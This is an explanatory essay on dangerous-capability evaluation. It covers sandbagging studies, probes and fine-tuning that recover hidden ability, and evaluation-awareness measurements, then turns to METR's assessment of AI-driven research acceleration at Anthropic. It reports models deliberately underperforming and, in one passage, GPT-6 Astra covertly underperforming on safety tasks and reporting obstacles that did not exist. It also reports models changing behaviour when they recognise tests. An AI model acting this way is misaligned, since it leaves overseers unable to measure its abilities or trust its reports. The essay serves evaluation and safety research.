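An evaluator who has the right tools and enough attempts still has to consider sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report allows that a model might deliberately do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities, either because a person told it to or of its own accord. A model acting on its own might do this to improve its chances of being deployed.

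*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance. Researchers from AISI, the safety organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a team of evaluators. The red team fine-tuned two of the models to underperform on certain tests, and kept a way to restore their full scores to prove they still had the ability. The other three were not trained to underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to see whether the evaluators would mistake these for signs of sandbagging.

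The blue team played the evaluators. It didn't know how many models were holding back, and it could compare each one only with a weaker model known to be honest. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to each model that held back and no more than 50% to each honest one. It also had to give understandable evidence. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

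| Model | Actual behaviour | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Held back on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Held back on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities, and the 90% requirement gave it a reason to. But its ranking was also wrong.

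Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's mistakes, while the honest models' odd habits looked suspicious. Better prompts raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 8 points, which rightly made the blue team suspicious, but prompting was unreliable overall. The team had more success with linear probes, simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for a pattern, in this case one associated with deception. The probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models on many tests. But they also gave false alarms for the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

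Training worked best, and both sandbagging models recovered their full performance on a test after fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a question from the same test. One example is too little to teach a model much chemistry or programming, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. Training on other tests didn't work, and neither did training the models not to refuse. The blue team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises, but later analysis indicated that doing so would have revealed its sandbagging.

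The honest models sometimes improved after training too, as Baobab did on a set of hard science questions, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Whether a model was sandbagging matters a great deal to a developer deciding whether to trust it, but much less to an evaluator estimating its capability. The evaluator can train every model in the same way and record the higher score, without deciding why the first one was low.

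The main obstacle is that evaluators need a correct demonstration. They can write one for a harmless laboratory protocol or a known software flaw, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can't write one for an ability that exceeds their own, such as finding a type of vulnerability that no person has discovered.

Taylor and colleagues also warn that models researchers have altered to underperform may be easier to restore than models that underperform on their own. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. A real case might be easier to catch in one respect, because the model's written reasoning might include a plan to underperform.

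A finding about GPT-6 Astra gives some reason to doubt that last point. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI report on matched coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the instructions presented a task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities research. In real safety work, it had abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Its reasoning in most of these sessions showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

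This may not have been sandbagging in the strict sense. Marcus Williams wrote that there was no evidence of strategy, and that the model might have found the tasks suspect but not wanted to refuse openly. The effect on the score is the same either way. Someone who had seen only the 10% result would have underestimated the model by more than a third, and only a second version of the tasks revealed the difference. Comparing versions requires no theory about the model's motives, but it works only if the evaluator thinks of the right difference to test.

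### Internal signs of suppressed ability

If transcripts can mislead, evaluators might look inside the model for signs of suppression. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) borrow a method from neuroscience to study attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. They treat two heads as connected if their activity rises and falls together over many questions.

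Researchers gave four open models 400 general-knowledge questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. They kept the strongest quarter of the connections between attention heads and sorted the heads into groups that worked together. When the models had an incentive to fail, connections within the groups became sparser in all four models, under each of four grouping methods. The decrease ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording the honest instructions changed the figure by at most 0.24 points, so even the smallest decrease was larger than the effect of rewording, though only slightly.

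Niyigaba and colleagues then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections. This recovered more of the missing accuracy than switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads, and it lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the model was answering honestly. This is better evidence than the pattern alone because it shows that these heads contribute to the poor performance.

Evaluators can't yet use the pattern to rule out sandbagging in a new model. The method compares a model's activity when it is honest with its activity when it is holding back, and an evaluator who suspects sandbagging has no run known to be honest. The prompt also gave the models an incentive to fail, so part of the difference may come from following that prompt and might not appear in a model that held back for its own reasons.

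Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, had less success with an intervention of this kind. They told Llama-3.3-70B to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. They then strengthened or weakened internal features that seemed related to deception or to tests. The best setting recovered 25% of the lost accuracy, whereas adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest real use recovered 83%. Changing a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so some of the improvement from the other features may have come from disturbing the model in general.

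On questions with four options, guessing would give a score of about 25%. A model that scores far below that on 1,000 questions must be recognising some correct answers and avoiding them. This check needs only the score, but it can detect underperformance only when the score falls below chance.

### Recognising a test

The sentence about real use helped because a model can behave differently when it recognises a test. Nguyen and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones. In three of four sets of deception tests, the probes classified more than 80% of the prompts as test-like, with a high of 100%. In the fourth set, they classified 37% as test-like.

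Measurements from 2026 show that evaluation awareness is common in newer models, though researchers count it in different ways. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in an OpenAI safety test and in similar real situations. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (Infobae, 2026) gives the rates at which those models mentioned a test in their reasoning. Forkast reports results from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures.

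| Models | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six OpenAI models, safety test | Reasoning mentions a test | 57.0–83.7% |
| The same models, real coding work | Reasoning mentions a test | 4.6–23.5% |
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Model states that it is in an alignment test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model states that it is in an alignment test | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs link awareness of a test to a choice | 32% |
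| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |

The drop from 43% to 16% doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at recognising tests, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. Anthropic's figures are based on its models' internal activity, so they don't depend on a model mentioning the test, but the company acknowledges that its models may notice tests more often than its researchers can detect.

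Evaluation awareness seems to grow with capability. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published around the start of December 2026, says that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look planted. A test may therefore seem less realistic to newer models than it did to older ones. OpenAI has also found that reasoning about such aspects of a situation increased during capabilities-focused reinforcement learning in o3 and newer models. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

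Chinese models show the pattern too. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that they went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, The Next Web's article on the same research, adds that more capable models have consistently shown higher rates of evaluation awareness.

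An evaluator can't work out how to adjust a score from these rates alone. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and that a capable model would notice the test 70% of the time and otherwise fail it 5% of the time. If noticing has no effect, a failure lowers the chance that the model has the ability to about 5%. If noticing makes the model hold back half the time, a capable model would fail about 38% of the time, and a failure lowers the chance only to about 28%. For this reason, cheema objects that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little indication of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

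The direction of the effect has varied where researchers have measured it. Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae. Most people would have expected a model to behave better when it suspected a test.

The models seem to have failed because they often misidentified the test's purpose. Attempts in which the model correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Attempts in which it misidentified the test as being about resisting malicious instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models only that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or wrong purpose moved the results substantially in opposite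 directions. The study covered only six models, and its test cases matched the real ones only approximately, but the experiment with instructions makes the explanation fairly convincing.

That test measured propensity, but the same misunderstanding could affect a test of skill. A model asked to write a harmless exploit might mistake the exercise for a test of whether it will refuse, and so do the exercise badly.

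A small experiment with Anthropic's models found an effect in the more familiar direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models, in one line added to a task where they could cheat, that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative. It may also be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line mentions behaviour and so hints at the test's purpose. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a correction measured on one model will apply to its successor.

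More attempts don't help with this problem when every attempt contains the same sign that it is a test. To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI starts from anonymized real conversations and has another model simulate the tools' responses. It acknowledges that errors in the simulation can still reveal the test. Even so, the models that did better in OpenAI's test also tended to do better in real use, so a distorted test may still rank models correctly. Showing that a model falls below a threshold is harder, because that depends on its actual level of ability.

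Tests of knowledge are also harder to make realistic, since multiple-choice questions about viruses look like an exam however carefully they are written. Training the model on a correct demonstration is more promising for such tests, because it doesn't depend on the model mistaking the test for real use. So far, though, the evidence that this training restores hidden ability comes from models that the researchers themselves had altered.

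## Inferring research ability from a developer's rate of progress

The tests described so far give a model a task and record whether it succeeds. No such test measures AI's ability to speed up AI research, because the relevant outcome is how quickly a whole company improves its models. Evaluators therefore have to look for signs that the company is progressing faster, then work out how much of the change is due to AI.

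Anthropic has a threshold for this capability, known as "dramatic acceleration", which it sets at two years of progress in one. The effect of AI on a company's pace is a ratio:

speed-up = progress with AI ÷ progress the same company would have made without AI

Nobody can measure the second quantity, because there is no version of Anthropic that works without AI. The closest substitute is the company's past pace, but its staff, computing power and methods have changed since then. Research also tends to get harder as the easy improvements run out, so a company might need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its old pace. A comparison with the past would then show no speed-up.

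The threshold is also slow to observe. A company needs a full year of data to show that it has made two years of progress in one, and by then it may have had the capability for a year. Evaluators have four main sources of earlier evidence: research benchmarks, the share of code that AI writes, staff surveys and the slope of a capabilities index.

### Research benchmarks and share of code

Developers can give a model small research tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making a training program run faster. These tasks were useful for testing weaker models, because a model that fails them is unlikely to transform a research programme. But strong models now pass them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a reader's summary of Anthropic's report, notes that the company's best task-based tests had saturated. A pass shows that a model can do short, well-specified pieces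 of research, but it is little evidence about the rest of a researcher's job.

Saturation also makes it hard to tell whether progress is speeding up. After Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's time-horizon suite, Understanding AI pointed out that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

The share of code that AI writes is easier to track. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. That share could accompany almost any change in speed. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day by hand. If AI now writes 80 of those lines, AI's share is 80%. If the team still writes 100 lines and AI adds another 400, AI's share is also 80%, but total output is five times as large.

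The total amount of code is therefore more informative than the share, but it still has to be converted into research. Economists often combine inputs by raising each to a power that reflects its importance. If coding accounts for a third of a researcher's output, one version is

output = code¹ᐟ³ × other work²ᐟ³

Output doubles with eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, because the cube root of 8 is 2. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) used more general formulas of this kind. In one version, which allowed AI to speed up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the researchers' output rose by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66.

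METR also gave reasons why new code might be worth less than old code. AI may write more than twice as many lines to do the same job. Researchers may be producing a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before, and METR considered a case in which such code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as normal code. In the example above, the seven extra units of code would then be worth between 0.35 and 1.4 normal units, and the researcher's output would rise by only 11% to 34%. Researchers may also write code because they enjoy working with AI, even if it adds nothing to their research.

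A company's research pace can rise less than its researchers' output, because experiments also require computing power and AI assistance doesn't by itself supply more chips. If labour and computing power count equally in a formula like the one above, doubling every researcher's output speeds up research by a factor of only 1.41, and doubling the pace requires four times the output. So Anthropic could correctly say that its overall research had sped up by well under a factor of two even if each researcher was getting more than twice as much done.

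### Staff surveys and METR's developer trials

One way to estimate how much AI helps researchers is to ask them. A LessWrong thread started by wunan quotes a summary of an Anthropic system card (the document that a developer publishes about a new model), which says that heavy users of AI reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. The gap suggests that a few people gave very large answers. For example, if five people answer 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 8, the median is 2 and the mean is about 3.1.

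One participant in the thread didn't believe the figures because of a randomised trial METR had run in early 2025. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？*, a Japanese article whose title asks whether AI really makes coding faster, describes the trial. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

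The developers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had reduced the time by 20%.

These models are now very old, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI helps people today. It is still useful as a check on self-reports. If people can mistake a 19% slowdown for a 20% speed-up in work they know well, evaluators shouldn't take a reported doubling at face value. But they also shouldn't divide every new report by the error METR found in 2025, since the size of that error may depend on the tools and on people's experience with them.

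METR tried to get a current figure by starting a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they don't trust its results. Many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from AI, so their absence lowers the estimate. Suppose AI makes half of all developers twice as fast and the other half 10% faster. If the first half stay away, the trial will measure a gain of 10%.

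METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Some participants now ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long each task took. Someone who supervises three agents for an hour and finishes three tasks has spent an hour on each by the clock, but perhaps given each only 20 minutes of attention. As AI improves, it seems to get harder to find a comparison group that will work without it.

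Even when people report their speed accurately, surveys can mislead because a gain in speed may not bring an equal gain in value. METR (2026) made this distinction in May, writing about a survey of AI use. Someone might use AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, but find only two worth having. METR therefore thinks gains in speed probably overstate gains in value, though they can also miss cases where AI makes more valuable work possible. Gains in value are closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but respondents find them harder to judge.

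### The slope of a capabilities index

The remaining proxy is how fast a company's models improve, which should increase if AI is speeding up research. It doesn't require anyone to estimate their own productivity. Anthropic measures this with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* reports that Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The two indexes aren't directly comparable because few benchmarks link the internal scores to the public ones.

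Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen date and one after it, and divides the slopes:

acceleration = points per year after the break ÷ points per year before it

If the index rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the acceleration is 1.9. This result depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. If the earlier benchmarks missed some of the progress and the true earlier rate was 13 points a year, the acceleration would be about 1.5. With only a year of data after the break, overstating the latest model's score by 3 points could also raise the estimate from 1.9 to 2.2.

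The slope reflects everything that raises scores, including new ideas, new staff and better data. It also lags behind AI's contribution, because older models helped to build each new system. The index has no natural unit, so a different scale could make the same history look steadier or steeper.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. In Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explains that its estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which discusses the same data, thezvi points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. An outsider using this proxy may therefore miss an acceleration until months after it begins.

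### Anthropic's assessments from February to September

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence from internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model.

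METR reviewed that section in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. It mainly criticized the survey for having too few respondents, overly coarse answer options and unhelpfully framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

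Its other major objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it unaided. A survey showing that no model can replace a researcher would be reassuring about full automation, but it wouldn't show whether researchers who use models are working twice as fast.

METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. This later evidence supported the February conclusion but not the argument for it, since Anthropic couldn't have cited months of uneventful deployment in February. METR recommended a larger and better survey and measures that would give earlier warning.

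Anthropic published its next report on 14 August. It rated the risk from automated research as low, though ai.rud.is found that it did so with noticeably less conviction now that the best tests had saturated. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the same private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

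None of these measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Brinsa reports METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which seems right. Anthropic had not ruled out a doubling, but its public wording read as if it had. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as writing that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

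METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) applies this approach to the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

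In September, Anthropic held that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress. According to thezvi, that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Progress could have doubled without contradicting Anthropic's position, if the doubling was not sustained or had causes other than AI. Determining whether Anthropic had reached its threshold therefore required measuring the rate of progress and estimating how much of it was due to AI.

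### METR's assessment of November 2026

By then METR was already working on both problems inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an investigation of just over eleven weeks by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. The investigators interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on computing power, headcount, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these models included three that finished training between July and October.

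METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR had not expected this, because it thought diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power meant that a clear acceleration would require a remarkable increase in something else. Most of the project's staff accepted the estimate of a doubling, but some still disagreed.

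The published estimates vary a good deal:

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

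The confidence interval covers noise in the scores, assuming the main method is right. The range across methods is wider, and its lower end would mean almost nothing had changed. Someone with only the benchmark data could reasonably believe that progress had accelerated without being at all sure that the acceleration was close to a doubling.

The estimate of 1.4 deserves particular attention because it uses more models. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case the old rate was too low and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would give less reason to lower its own figure. Outsiders can't decide between these explanations from the published numbers.

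METR gave other reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The early rate might have been unusually low for reasons unrelated to measurement, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. In the other direction, some growth rates appeared to have risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Anthropic's benchmarks were also increasingly saturated, which made them a poor basis for measuring the newest models.

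All of these figures concern tasks with checkable answers. Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" ones. Research at a company includes many messy tasks, such as deciding whether a surprising result is worth a month of work.

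Some evidence suggests that the difference is large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon predicted. This is a good reason to doubt that a doubled slope on an index means a doubling in useful research. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures in the same detail, so his comparison can't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

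### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A faster pace supports Anthropic's September claim only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. It was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thought other causes had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, with AI's share growing afterwards.

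To estimate such a percentage, METR had to consider what else had changed at the company, ask staff what had helped, and judge how much of the improvement the other changes didn't explain. A lucky run of research ideas would be hard to distinguish from AI assistance, especially if researchers had used AI while working on them. Pachocki attributed the recent steep fall in OpenAI's prediction error mostly to long-term investment, so a sudden acceleration at an AI company doesn't have to come mainly from AI.

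If the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has raised it to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is below the threshold of a doubling and would be consistent with Anthropic's statement in September. For AI alone to have doubled the pace, the total acceleration would have to be 2.25, which is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's numbers therefore neither confirm nor rule out a doubling due to AI.

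Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, reached a firmer conclusion. In a comment that thezvi quotes, she writes that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her conclusion is natural if the threshold concerns the company's total pace, since METR found roughly two years of progress in one year. It is much less clear that the company crossed the threshold if only AI's contribution counts.

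Staff reported far larger gains in informal Slack polls, where users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't translate directly into a faster company.

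The second reason can't easily explain the whole discrepancy. If every researcher really produced 12 times as much and labour counted for half of progress, the company would be moving about 3.5 times as fast, which is above the top of METR's range. Either labour counts for considerably less than half, or the staff overestimated their gains, as the developers in the 2025 trial did. Both seem likely. Still, METR considered the interviews and surveys, taken together, consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

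METR was also told that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. It understood that models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by themselves, though researchers described "signs of life". While a company's researchers still make the important decisions, their speed limits its future progress. METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident it had found them all.

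### The redacted evidence and Anthropic's reply

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material, which includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of the bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say it had relied on this evidence, but not what the evidence showed.

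The public figures are therefore only part of METR's case, and readers can't tell whether the rest makes it much stronger. thezvi thinks METR is implying that it does. This is plausible, since METR's staff moved from expecting no substantial acceleration to believing in a doubling. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several reasonable interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so people with the full data could still disagree by a lot.

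Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment beyond free use of the models, but it depends on companies for access and acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its access in future. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

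Anthropic had incentives both to understate and to overstate its progress. Admitting to a doubling could put it over its threshold, but it was also preparing to go public and had reason to look fast-moving. An outside estimate is valuable partly because readers don't have to work out which incentive was stronger.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied on the day of publication in a statement that ETV Bharat prints in full. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

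This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods. It is less convincing as a reason to withhold evidence of how much of the acceleration AI caused, because Anthropic could probably summarise some of that evidence without teaching a competitor anything useful. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its scaling policy. To settle whether it has reached the threshold, Anthropic would have to state which past rate it compares against and whether progress from causes other than AI counts.

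## How developers and laws use conservative default assumptions

METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed-up ranged from below the company's threshold to above it. Estimates of dangerous capabilities often fall on both sides of a threshold, and a developer with a finished model usually has to act before anyone can narrow the range. Developers and lawmakers therefore decide in advance what to do while it is unknown whether a model has crossed a threshold.

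Developers and laws use three main kinds of conservative default. A presumption treats a model as capable until someone shows that it isn't. A margin requires action at a set distance below the threshold. A limit forbids developers from exceeding a chosen value of a proxy until they meet some condition.

Suppose a company decides that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and estimates that its new model would score between 70 and 85 with the best elicitation. Under a presumption, the company adds safeguards because it can't rule out a score of 80. Under a margin of 15 points, it would have started adding them when a model reached 65. Under a limit, it might agree to stop training at 75 until it had a reliable way to monitor the model, whatever it believed about the danger.

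Some rules combine a presumption with a margin. In 2025, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The presumption was that a model needed safeguards until the company found otherwise, and "sufficiently far" added the margin. Amazon's policy, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has the opposite default. It calls for safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's wording would require safeguards for the model with a range of 70 to 85, but Amazon's would not.

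### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections against misuse and theft. Its policy required these protections for models above its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic released Opus 4 without knowing whether it had reached that threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on some substitute tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. Anthropic said that assessments take longer as models approach a threshold, and it was still evaluating Opus 4 at the time.

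Anthropic didn't apply the presumption to every model or every danger. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved more modestly, and Anthropic judged that it didn't approach the threshold. It also concluded that Opus 4 didn't need the stricter ASL-4 protections. A large improvement over a model that Anthropic had already cleared triggered the presumption. Without such a trigger, a developer would have to apply every safeguard to every model.

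The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that monitored users' requests and Opus 4's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic meant them to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections. It expected an attacker to need help over a long period, so it didn't try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also paid people to report jailbreaks and let vetted users apply for exemptions.

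Anthropic used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that store them. The weights are so large that a thief would need either a long time or an unusually fast transfer, and security staff could notice and block a fast transfer.

Anthropic had decided to prepare these protections soon after releasing 3.7 Sonnet, partly because it expected the first version to need a lot of fixing. It said it might remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The default assumption could therefore be overturned, but Anthropic itself would decide whether to overturn it.

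### ChatGPT agent

Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer to carry out tasks. The company treated it as "High" in biology, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help novices, and the test results were mixed.

| Test | ChatGPT agent's result |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score |
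| Correcting errors in laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert |
| Ten hard biology questions that rely on literature searches | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |
| Designing DNA fragments | Perfect in nearly every run |
| Planning to obtain a pathogen by evading controls | Partly successful |

OpenAI also asked seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that didn't refuse requests. The experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could set back even semi-experienced attackers by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

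OpenAI argued for caution because small improvements add up. Its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, so several improvements that each looked minor could carry a later model over the threshold. For example, suppose the threshold is 100 and five successive models score 90, 93, 96, 99 and 102, each with an uncertainty of 5 points. A developer who acts only when a new model is clearly better than the last one will never act, even though the fifth model is probably over the threshold.

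The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, automated monitoring, and action against users' accounts. Fortune (2025) adds that the system flagged potentially unsafe requests for experts to review. OpenAI designed these measures around the steps an attacker would have to complete and the points where AI would help most. The safeguards also covered help to experts, although the High threshold concerns only novices. In August, OpenAI made the same presumption about GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence.

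### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI later used a more explicit procedure for cyberattacks. Its High level covers models that remove bottlenecks that stop attackers from operating on a larger scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In November 2025, OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected capability to keep rising rapidly. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High.

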